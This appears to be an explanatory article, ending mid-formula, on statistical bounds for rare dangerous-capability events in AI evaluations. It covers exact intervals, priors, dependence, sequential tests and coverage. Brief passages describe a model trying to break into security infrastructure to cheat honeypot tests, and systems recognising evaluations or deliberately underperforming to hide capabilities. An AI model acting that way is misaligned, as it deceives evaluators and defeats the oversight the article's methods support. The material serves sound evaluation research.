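# Uncertainty bounds for rare-event estimates in AI capability evaluation

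## What is estimated and what coverage means

An AI capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors use these tests to judge whether a system could carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or act against its operators' instructions. Because every result comes from a finite number of trials, careful evaluators report it with an uncertainty bound, which is a range that, under stated assumptions, contains the true value with a stated probability. Calculating these bounds is routine for common events, but the events that worry safety researchers most seldom happen or have hardly happened yet, so there is little data on them.

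### Two senses of "rare"

Evaluators use "rare" for two quantities. The success rate, written *p*, is the probability that a system shows the dangerous behaviour in one trial, under a stated elicitation procedure and scoring rule. The elicitation procedure is whatever evaluators do to draw the behaviour out (prompts, tools, number of attempts), and the scoring rule determines which outputs count. A system that shows the behaviour in one run out of 100,000 has a small *p*. The capability level, or true state, is the category a system belongs to, such as below or above a danger threshold, whether or not the tests show it. A level is rare when few systems have reached it.

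A model's capability and how often it shows a behaviour are separate quantities, and a more capable model can show the behaviour less often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated at its highest level of cyber capability. It also described "honeypot" tests, in which a model faces very hard tasks and could cheat by breaking into the security infrastructure around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model without that designation, tried to reach the bait targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

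They also require different data. A laboratory can run one system ten thousand times and get ten thousand observations that bear on *p*, but it still has only one example of the level that system has reached. More compute allows more trials, but it doesn't add to the very small number of such systems.

### What the success rate belongs to

A success rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model, though reports often quote it as a property of the model alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. The rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100%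 with several. All three figures are correct, because each is the *p* of a different set-up. A narrow interval around 5% could have been valid for the original procedure but no use for estimating the risk from an attacker with better software.

The choice of queries matters as much. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently. It reported those results for Astra as available through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work, rather than for the default product. Likewise, the 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is for the model without its production safeguards. Each combination of access tier and safeguards has its own *p*, which must be estimated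 separately.

A little notation shows what a single *p* can hide. Let *e(q)* be the elicitation probability of a query *q*: the probability that this one fixed query produces the target behaviour when evaluators sample the model repeatedly. If they draw queries from a distribution *Q*, then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}[e(q)].$$

If evaluators allow *k* independent attempts per query and count any success, the rate becomes $\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}[1-(1-e(q))^k]$, where $e(q)$ is the probability that a single attempt at query *q* succeeds. Suppose *p*, the average of $e(q)$, is 0.001. Every query might have an elicitation probability of 0.001, in which case a user who tries any one of them a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or one query in a thousand might work every time and the rest never. Retrying a failed query would then achieve nothing, but anyone who found a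 working one could repeat the harm at will. A test with one attempt per query cannot distinguish these cases.

### Capability levels in developers' frameworks

Developers publish frameworks that define capability levels and tie safeguards to them. OpenAI uses "High" in cybersecurity for models that can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Above it stands "Critical". By the definition in *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

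- It can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, with no person helping.
- It can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first treated a deployed model as High in February 2026. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets different thresholds. One, which Anthropic calls CB-1 when it reports on models, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A system meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A system meets it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced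 team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The AI research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated to roughly double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Some of these levels are no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and judged that it did not cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic wrote that it later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections, again treating the model as CB-1. CB-1 is therefore no longer rare at Anthropic, though CB-2 still is. OpenAI's Critical cyber level had no models until September.

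Treating a model as having reached a level is a decision about safeguards, which a developer can make before the evidence is conclusive. If a statistician uses past systems as labelled examples, the labels record these decisions, and the true states may differ. The definitions also leave room for judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers and found that all scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Definitions can also be reworded. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote its definition of the AI research threshold. It said the change was for clarity and did not significantly alter the substance.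 A bound on the probability that a system is "above the threshold" is meaningful only while the definition of the threshold stays fixed.

### Intervals, sets and the kinds of coverage

Uncertainty about these quantities can be expressed in three ways. The first is a confidence interval for *p*, a range computed from trial results by a fixed procedure. Whatever the true value of *p*, the procedure produces a range that contains it with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage level, the permitted probability of missing the true value (for example, 0.05). This probability refers to repetitions of the whole experiment; any single interval either contains *p* or does not.

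A credible interval starts from a prior, the analyst's probability distribution over *p* before the trials. The analyst updates the prior on the results and reports a range that contains *p* with probability 1 − α under the updated distribution. Most readers want this kind of statement, but it depends on the prior. If *p* were really drawn from that prior, credible intervals would contain the true value in a fraction 1 − α of cases on average. For a particular *p*, especially one to which the prior gives little weight, they may almost always miss.

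A prediction set contains the outcomes that a procedure identifies as plausible for a new case. A large set indicates high uncertainty. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses *X* for what one observes about the case, *Y* for its unknown outcome and *C(X)* for the prediction set. In capability evaluation, *X* might be a new system's test results and *Y* its true capability level, and *C(X)* could be "low or medium".

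Coverage is the probability that the interval or set contains the true value. This probability depends on what one averages over, and there are four main choices for prediction sets.

Average coverage, also called marginal coverage, means that $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ over the whole population of cases. State-conditional coverage means that the same level holds for each true state, so $P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every *y*. Researchers in conformal prediction call this label-conditional or class-conditional coverage. An ordinary confidence interval for *p* has an analogous guarantee that holds at each value of *p*, which classical statisticians call pointwise coverage. Input-conditional coverage means that the level holds for each input the evaluator might see, so $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every *x*. If the input is a test score, for example, the probability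 is taken over all systems with that score, whatever their true levels.

The remaining kind conditions on the calibration set, the cases with known outcomes from which a method sets its threshold. An evaluator has only one such set, and it may be an unlucky one. For split conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new case against calibration cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much this luck matters. If the *n* calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution, the scores have no ties and (1 − α)(*n* + 1) is a whole number, then coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution:

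$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{calibration set}) \sim \text{Beta}\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\ \alpha(n+1)\big).$$

The procedure's real coverage has a mean of exactly 1 − α and a variance of α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). With α = 0.05 and 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, which few evaluators would object to. With 19 cases, a plausible number when the cases are frontier AI systems, the standard deviation is 4.8 points, and there is a 13.5% chance that real coverage is below 90%.

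### A rule that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that of all systems 90% are low, 9% medium and 1% high in some dangerous capability. An evaluator adopts the rule of always reporting "low or medium", without looking at any test. Its average coverage is

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99.$$

The rule comfortably passes a 95% standard, and it misses every high system there is.

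Using the test results helps less than one might hope. Suppose a test flags 80% of systems at the "high" level and 5% of all others, and the evaluator adds "high" to the report whenever the test flags a system. The table compares both rules with a deliberately uninformative one that reports all three levels with probability 95% and otherwise reports nothing.

| Rule | Coverage if low | If medium | If high | Average |
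|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "low or medium" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| "Low or medium", plus "high" when flagged | 100% | 100% | 80% | 99.8% |
| All three levels 95% of the time, otherwise none | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The silly rule has the worst average but is the only one with 95% state-conditional coverage. It is still useless, because what it reports does not depend on the system being evaluated. Coverage therefore has to be considered together with how much a set rules out.

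The flagging rule shows that input-conditional coverage does not ensure coverage for the rare level either. The report always contains the truth for flagged systems, and it does so for 99.8% of unflagged ones because so few of them are high. Both figures exceed 95%, yet one high system in five gets a report of "low or medium". A Bayesian who took the 90/9/1 split as a prior would reach the same result, since "low or medium" is a credible set with probability 99.8% for an unflagged system. These calculations are correct, but they measure how often a report like this is right, while someone worried about dangerous systems wants to know how likely the report is to include that possibility when a system is dangerous.

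If a level makes up a share π of the population, average coverage of 1 − α allows a miss rate of up to α/π at that level, or 100% if α is larger than π. If high systems make up 1% of the population, the evaluator would need average coverage of 99.95% to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% among them. Methods that target coverage at each level directly limit these misses better, provided there are enough known cases of the level.

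Checking the always-"low or medium" rule against past systems may not reveal that it misses every high system. If 1% of systems are high, a random sample of 100 contains none of them with probability 37%, and the rule then covers every system in the sample. The shares will also change over time. If high systems grow from 1% of the population to 20%, the rule's average coverage drops from 99% to 80%. This shift seems the more realistic worry for a capability that developers have only just begun to declare reached.

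### Presence and absence

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task at least once under the test conditions, so Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as setting lower bounds on capability. Failure is weaker evidence. Repeated failures lower the upper bound on *p*, which can be calculated with exact intervals, but the bound never reaches zero and applies only to the procedure that the evaluators used. To show that a capability is absent, evaluators would have to rule out success with every prompt, tool and fine-tuning method that someone might try later, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to know when a system's full capability has been elicited.

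OpenAI's handling of Astra followed this pattern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated only that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. By 1 September it had positive evidence from expert-led tests. Astra had built one chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and another that gave an unprivileged user full control of a hardened operating system. Showing that a model can perform a single feat is easy, but showing that it has reached a capability level is somewhat less so. Critical capability is defined in terms of "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to judge that these successes were representative of more.

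For CB-2, the burden is instead to show that the model lacks the capability. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran automated evaluations and evaluations with human participants, and concluded that the model could not replace the expertise in question. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. Such a conclusion is only as reliable as the effort put into eliciting the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle do enough to rule out misuse, since they only need to be better than attackers at eliciting capabilities. They see no level of effort that would be enough for a system acting on its own, which might deliberately underperform in tests or use abilities that no evaluator found.

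Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the asymmetry into a formula. They place danger on a single scale, let $y_t$ be a system's true position on it, and take as their estimate $\hat{y}$ the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above $y_t$ always fail, so the estimate can be too low and never too high. (That assumes away false positives such as a contaminated benchmark.) If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k* along the scale, the probability of detecting that the system has passed a threshold *y\** is

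$$P(\hat{y} \ge y^*) = 1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}.$$

A system that has only just reached the threshold will almost certainly go undetected. Detection becomes 95% likely once the system is about 3/*k* beyond the threshold, so doubling the test sensitivity *k* halves that distance. Bova and colleagues concede that the sensitivity of real tests is usually hard to quantify, but without an estimate of it, an evaluator who has found nothing cannot tell how far past the threshold a system might already be.

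## Bounds from repeated trials and what a clean result shows

### The exact interval

Repeated trials give an upper limit on the success rate *p* even when none of them succeeds, and evaluators can calculate it without estimating how sensitive their tests are. They do have to assume that the *n* trials are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of showing the dangerous behaviour. The number of successes *K* then follows the binomial distribution:

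$$P(K=j \mid p)=\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard interval for this case in 1934. They obtained it by inverting tests. Take each candidate value of *p* in turn and calculate how surprising the observed count *k* would be if that candidate were the true rate. Discard the candidate if the probability of *k* or fewer successes is below α/2, or if the probability of *k* or more is below α/2. The interval consists of the candidates that remain, and its ends solve

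$$P(K \ge k \mid p_L)=\alpha/2, \qquad P(K \le k \mid p_U)=\alpha/2.$$

(With no successes the lower end is 0, and with no failures the upper end is 1.)

The interval excludes the true *p* only if one of the two tests rejects that value, and each test does so with probability at most α/2. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α at every value of *p*. It is usually somewhat higher because *K* must be a whole number, so the tail probabilities seldom equal exactly α/2.

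In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of its tests in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Ten attempts were enough to show that the model succeeds more than one time in fifty, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

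### The upper bound after no successes

When only the upper limit matters, evaluators can spend the whole of α on it. After a clean result the calculation is short, because a system with success rate *p* stays clean through *n* trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to α gives the bound

$$U = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n},$$

which for α = 0.05 is close to 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical studies with no adverse events.

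| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on *p* | Chance of a clean result if *p* is really 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | practically none |

If an evaluator reports a two-sided interval, half of α goes to the lower end and the upper end rises to about 3.7/*n*. Readers comparing two published bounds should check which convention each follows.

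These bounds are large, but no procedure with coverage of at least 1 − α at every success rate *p* can give smaller ones after a clean result. Suppose such a procedure reported an upper bound *u* smaller than $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ after *n* clean trials. A system whose success rate *p* lies between these two values produces a clean result with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is greater than α because *p* is less than $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. Each time this happens, the procedure reports *u*, which is below *p*. Its bound therefore falls below the true rate with probability greater than α, whatever it reports after other results, which contradicts the assumed coverage.

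The proof applies to any procedure that always gives the same bound for the same outcomes. A procedure that adds a random draw can sometimes report a lower bound, but few people would want a safety claim to depend on that draw. To justify a bound below 3/*n*, evaluators must either assume something about *p* in advance or collect more than pass-or-fail outcomes from ordinary trials, for instance by sampling so that the rare event occurs more often.

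### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Most published error bars come from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has an approximately normal distribution. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

After a clean result, $\hat p$ is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies certainty that the behaviour never happens. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found zero-width intervals on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, as well as intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%.

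Clean results are common when the behaviour is rare. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of showing no instances in 300 trials. When that happens, the nominal 95% interval is the single point zero, which excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 26% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the estimate varies, fails in the same way, because resampling 300 trials without the behaviour can only produce more trials without it.

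Bowyer and colleagues also measured coverage in simulations, drawing success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generating many small datasets for each. With 100 trials, the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval had 92.5% coverage. The Wilson interval, an approximation that works better for rates near 0 or 1, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both did well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice.

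That advice is sound for ordinary benchmarks but needs a qualification here. The simulations behind it measure average coverage over uniformly drawn true rates. Only 1% of those rates are below 1%, so poor coverage there would barely change the average. After 300 clean trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%, lower than the exact 0.99%, so by the proof above its coverage must fall below 95% at some true rate. For example, at a true rate of 0.9%, a clean result occurs 6.6% of the time, more than the 5% allowed, and the bound is too low each time. The shortfall is small, but an evaluator who needs a guarantee for a clean result has no reason to accept it, because the exact formula is just as easy to use.

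### What a prior adds

The convenient prior for a success rate is a Beta distribution, because after *s* successes and *f* failures a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). After *n* clean trials it becomes Beta(1, *n* + 1), and its 95% upper limit is

$$1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

This is the exact bound for one more clean trial than the evaluator ran. In general, a Beta(1, *b*) prior lowers the bound as much as *b* extra clean trials would. An evaluator who reports a bound of one in a million after 300 clean trials has used a prior equivalent to nearly three million clean trials, so the 300 real ones have hardly affected the result.

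Priors that sound equally neutral can also give different limits. After 300 clean trials, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another common default, gives an upper limit of about 0.64%, while the uniform prior gives 0.99%. A system with a true rate of 0.65% would pass all 300 trials 14% of the time, and the Jeffreys limit would be too low each time. The Jeffreys calculation is correct for someone who believes that prior, but the whole difference between the two limits comes from the choice of prior. Records of earlier models could justify an informative prior, but if the new model is more capable than they were, their clean records may not apply to it.

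Priors are more useful when an evaluation has several layers, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within domains. A hierarchical model gives every task its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a shared distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. Estimates for tasks with little data then also use information from the other tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for such models, built at the AI Security Institute and intended particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The paper also describes a trial on GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, in which models tended to solve a task either always or never. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary, fitted those results better than a plain binomial one.

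Suppose evaluators run 30 trials in each of ten domains and all 300 are clean. If the domains share a single rate, the bound is about 1%. If their rates are unrelated, each domain has its own bound of 9.5%. A hierarchical model, which borrows information across domains, normally gives a bound between these extremes, based on how much the results vary from one domain to another. Here the results don't vary because every domain has zero events, so the prior on the spread between domains largely determines the bound.

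*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same package, gives evidence that these models are stable. Its estimates of the effects of extra reasoning on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. A strong but mistaken prior would also produce stable estimates, so it is sensible to publish the bound under more than one model. Future Ethics, in its summary of a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, describes similar advice to choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and, in some cases, report several models.

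### When trials are not independent

All the bounds so far depend on the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 prompts at random, runs each ten times and sees no success. Treating these as 300 independent trials gives a bound of 1%. But each prompt may succeed either every time or never, in which case nine of its ten runs add no information.

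A cautious bound still holds however dependent the repeats are. The probability that all ten runs of a randomly drawn prompt are clean cannot exceed the probability that its first run is clean, which is 1 − *p*. For 30 independent prompts, the probability that every run is clean is therefore at most $(1-p)^{30}$, and the upper bound on *p* is 9.5%. The earlier proof shows that no procedure can safely report a smaller upper bound without some knowledge of how the repeats depend on one another, since they might add no information.

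Statisticians describe the cases in between with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same prompt are as varied as runs of different prompts and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per prompt, the standard correction divides the number of runs by the "design effect":

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Kaur warns that this formula is an approximation for variances and recommends a beta-binomial model for the final bound. The difference is noticeable for 30 prompts with ten clean runs each:

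| ρ | Effective trials | Bound from effective trials | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.74 | 39 | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The beta-binomial bounds are lower in the middle rows, but they assume that elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Calculating either column requires a value for ρ, and a clean result provides no information about ρ.

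The value of 0.74 comes from an experiment in Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, in which a small language model answered questions from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns templates of school mathematics questions into many variants. Across evaluations of 100 problems each, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both designs, so in the ten-template design the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

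Dependence was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories. The typical correlation within a repository was 0.03 to 0.04, and coverage fell only to 83% even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Applying a value of ρ from one kind of test to another therefore requires evidence. Both benchmarks also measure ordinary success, which occurs at rates far from zero, so the correlation for rare dangerous behaviour could be quite different.

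The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related problems instead of single ones. Qiu found that this gave 85% coverage with ten templates but 0% with a single repository, because resampling one group returns the same data every time. Estimating ρ from separate pilot data restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics tests. It did not work for the score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage on the ten-template design was only 76%. This failure is worrying for safety testing because attackers can also try many times.

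Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues gave a compatible result. They compared intervals on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian one based on a model of the grouping had the right coverage. But they generated the data from that same model and prior, which gave that interval an advantage.

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by running new prompts instead of repeats when the new prompts take no more effort. If they run 300 independently drawn prompts once each and see no successes, the upper bound on the average success rate is 1%, however much the elicitation probability varies between prompts. Three hundred paraphrases of 30 ideas don't give this bound because they aren't independent.

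Evaluators must also state which unit they are counting. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Dividing the same results more finely gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The protocol's safety decision compares the larger bound with a tolerance of 20% set in advance and uses the smaller one only as a description. This is the right choice because anyone can lower a bound by dividing the same evidence into more units.

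Kaur gives a published example in which the meaning of the result depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts. The exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%, but it is for the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in five samples. Users receive single responses, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the samples were harmful.

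Dependence is extreme if a model recognises the evaluation and withholds the behaviour in every run. The runs then share one cause, so they count as a single trial however many there are. The upper bound on the behaviour's rate after one clean trial is 95%.

### Testing a claim that *p* is below a threshold

A policy often needs a yes-or-no answer to whether *p* is below some acceptable rate $p_0$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set this up as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the capability is present at rate $p_0$ or higher, and evaluators may reject it only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low at that rate:

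$$P(K\le k \mid p_0)\le\alpha.$$

Showing that the event rate is below a threshold of 1% at α = 0.05 takes 299 clean trials. Ten clean trials cannot support a threshold below 26%, however safe the system is.

The test controls the chance of a false claim of safety. Its power is the chance that it supports a true one. A system with a success rate of 0.1% is well below the 1% threshold, but it will show at least one success in 299 trials 26% of the time and so fail a test that permits none. A system with a rate of 0.5% fails 78% of the time. Permitting more successes requires more trials:

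| Successes permitted | Trials needed for a 1% threshold | Power if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Power also falls as the true rate approaches the threshold. This gives a statistical reason for the AI Security Institute's position on arguments that a system is too weak to be dangerous. The institute accepts these arguments when the system's capabilities are low, but holds that confidence in them should decrease as test results approach the danger threshold.

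Evaluators are often tempted to add trials after a disappointing result. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one success, and run 174 more to try to pass the 473-trial test. Either test alone has an error rate of just under 5%. Under the combined plan, a system with a true rate of exactly 1% passes about 7.6% of the time, because it gets two chances to pass.

A sequential test is designed to account for repeated looks at the data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which compares the threshold rate, say 1%, with a specific lower rate, say 0.1%. Evaluators keep a running ratio of how probable the results are at 0.1% to how probable they are at 1%. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If evaluators stop when the ratio reaches 20 or falls to 1/20, claiming safety in the first case and withholding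 the claim in the second, each kind of error has a probability of at most 5%.

A run with no successes reaches 20 after 332 trials. For a system with a true rate of 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 628 that a fixed-size test needs for at least 95% power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. These reductions come from avoiding the larger samples needed to allow for occasional successes. By the same argument as before, a sequential test with a 5% error rate still can never declare *p* below 1% after fewer than 299 clean trials.

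A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remain valid together at every sample size, so evaluators can stop testing at any point. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct one for a new model's score and use earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow it fastest. They estimate performance on a fixed set of questions, which is easier than estimating a rate over all the prompts someone might write.

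Developers usually test several capabilities, and every test adds a chance of a false claim. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1% for each, a clean test needs 528 trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes' method, which ranks the tests by the strength of their evidence and applies less strict limits further down the ranking. This correction can be more powerful when several capabilities are clearly absent, but it requires that any dependence between the tests meet certain conditions.

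A developer that will declare a system safe only if all ten tests pass needs neither correction. If any capability is present at the threshold rate, the developer can wrongly declare the system safe only if that capability's test passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. However, this rule can have low power. If each test passes a safe system 90% of the time and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 35% of the time.

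Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against strict corrections such as Bonferroni because they can hide real risks. Their warning concerns studies of how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, where the null hypothesis is that the model adds nothing, so a stricter test makes danger harder to report. It doesn't conflict with using the same correction when the null hypothesis is that the capability is present, because the correction then makes safety harder to claim. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They also advise researchers who find no significant effect to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, which is close to what Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose.

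### How far a clean result should shift belief

The probability that a system is safe depends on both the test results and what one believed before the test. A preprint by Kaur, of the research group at the security company APIsec, separates the two by calculating how much a result should change the odds.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first the risk is elevated and the success rate is $p_u$. Under the second it is acceptable and the rate is $rp_u$, where *r* is usually one half. A clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

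$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same result is strong evidence against elevated risk.

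To get the ratio down to some target τ, evaluators need approximately

$$n \ge \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

trials. The target follows from what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of elevated risk are $O_0$, release is justified when τ is at most $1/(LO_0)$. A regulator who puts *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

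Every testing budget therefore has an "evidential ceiling", the furthest that one result can shift the odds. Solving for the rate gives the point below which a clean result on the largest feasible benchmark, of $N_{\max}$ prompts, cannot reach the target:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts and *r* = ½, the odds cannot be halved if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The regulator's target of 0.01 cannot be met if the rate is below about 9 in 100,000. For anything more complicated than single prompts, 100,000 trials is a generous budget. The AI Security Institute notes that solving one agentic task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, so that many trials would cost tens of millions of dollars.

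These limits assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the ratio *r* stays fixed. Clustered prompts, which are not independent, raise the limit further. With *r* fixed, the acceptable rate shrinks with the dangerous rate, and the two become harder to tell apart. If the acceptable hypothesis were that the behaviour never occurs, *r* would be zero, evaluators would need only half as many trials, and the formula would match the one for the exact bound. A clean result is also stronger evidence than Kaur's formula gives if an unsafe system might have a rate well above $p_u$. A limit still exists, but it depends partly on which two rates evaluators compare.

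Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts and *r* = ½, this happens when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a single failure is evidence against the system, but it is weaker than the evidence a clean result would give in the system's favour. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than a clean result would. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing just one suggests the rate is lower. When the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

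Kaur also compared the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At 0.1%, a clean result would occur 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. None of the suites has 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model compared. The comparison considers only the number of prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites do not measure harmful output, since XSTest checks for unnecessary refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The comparison still shows that existing suites are far too small for harms at rates of 0.01% or lower.

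Larger benchmarks are an expensive way to fix this, and better elicitation can achieve much more. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a procedure draws out the behaviour if the system is dangerous and $q_0$ the probability that it does so if the system is acceptable. Each independent clean trial then carries

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

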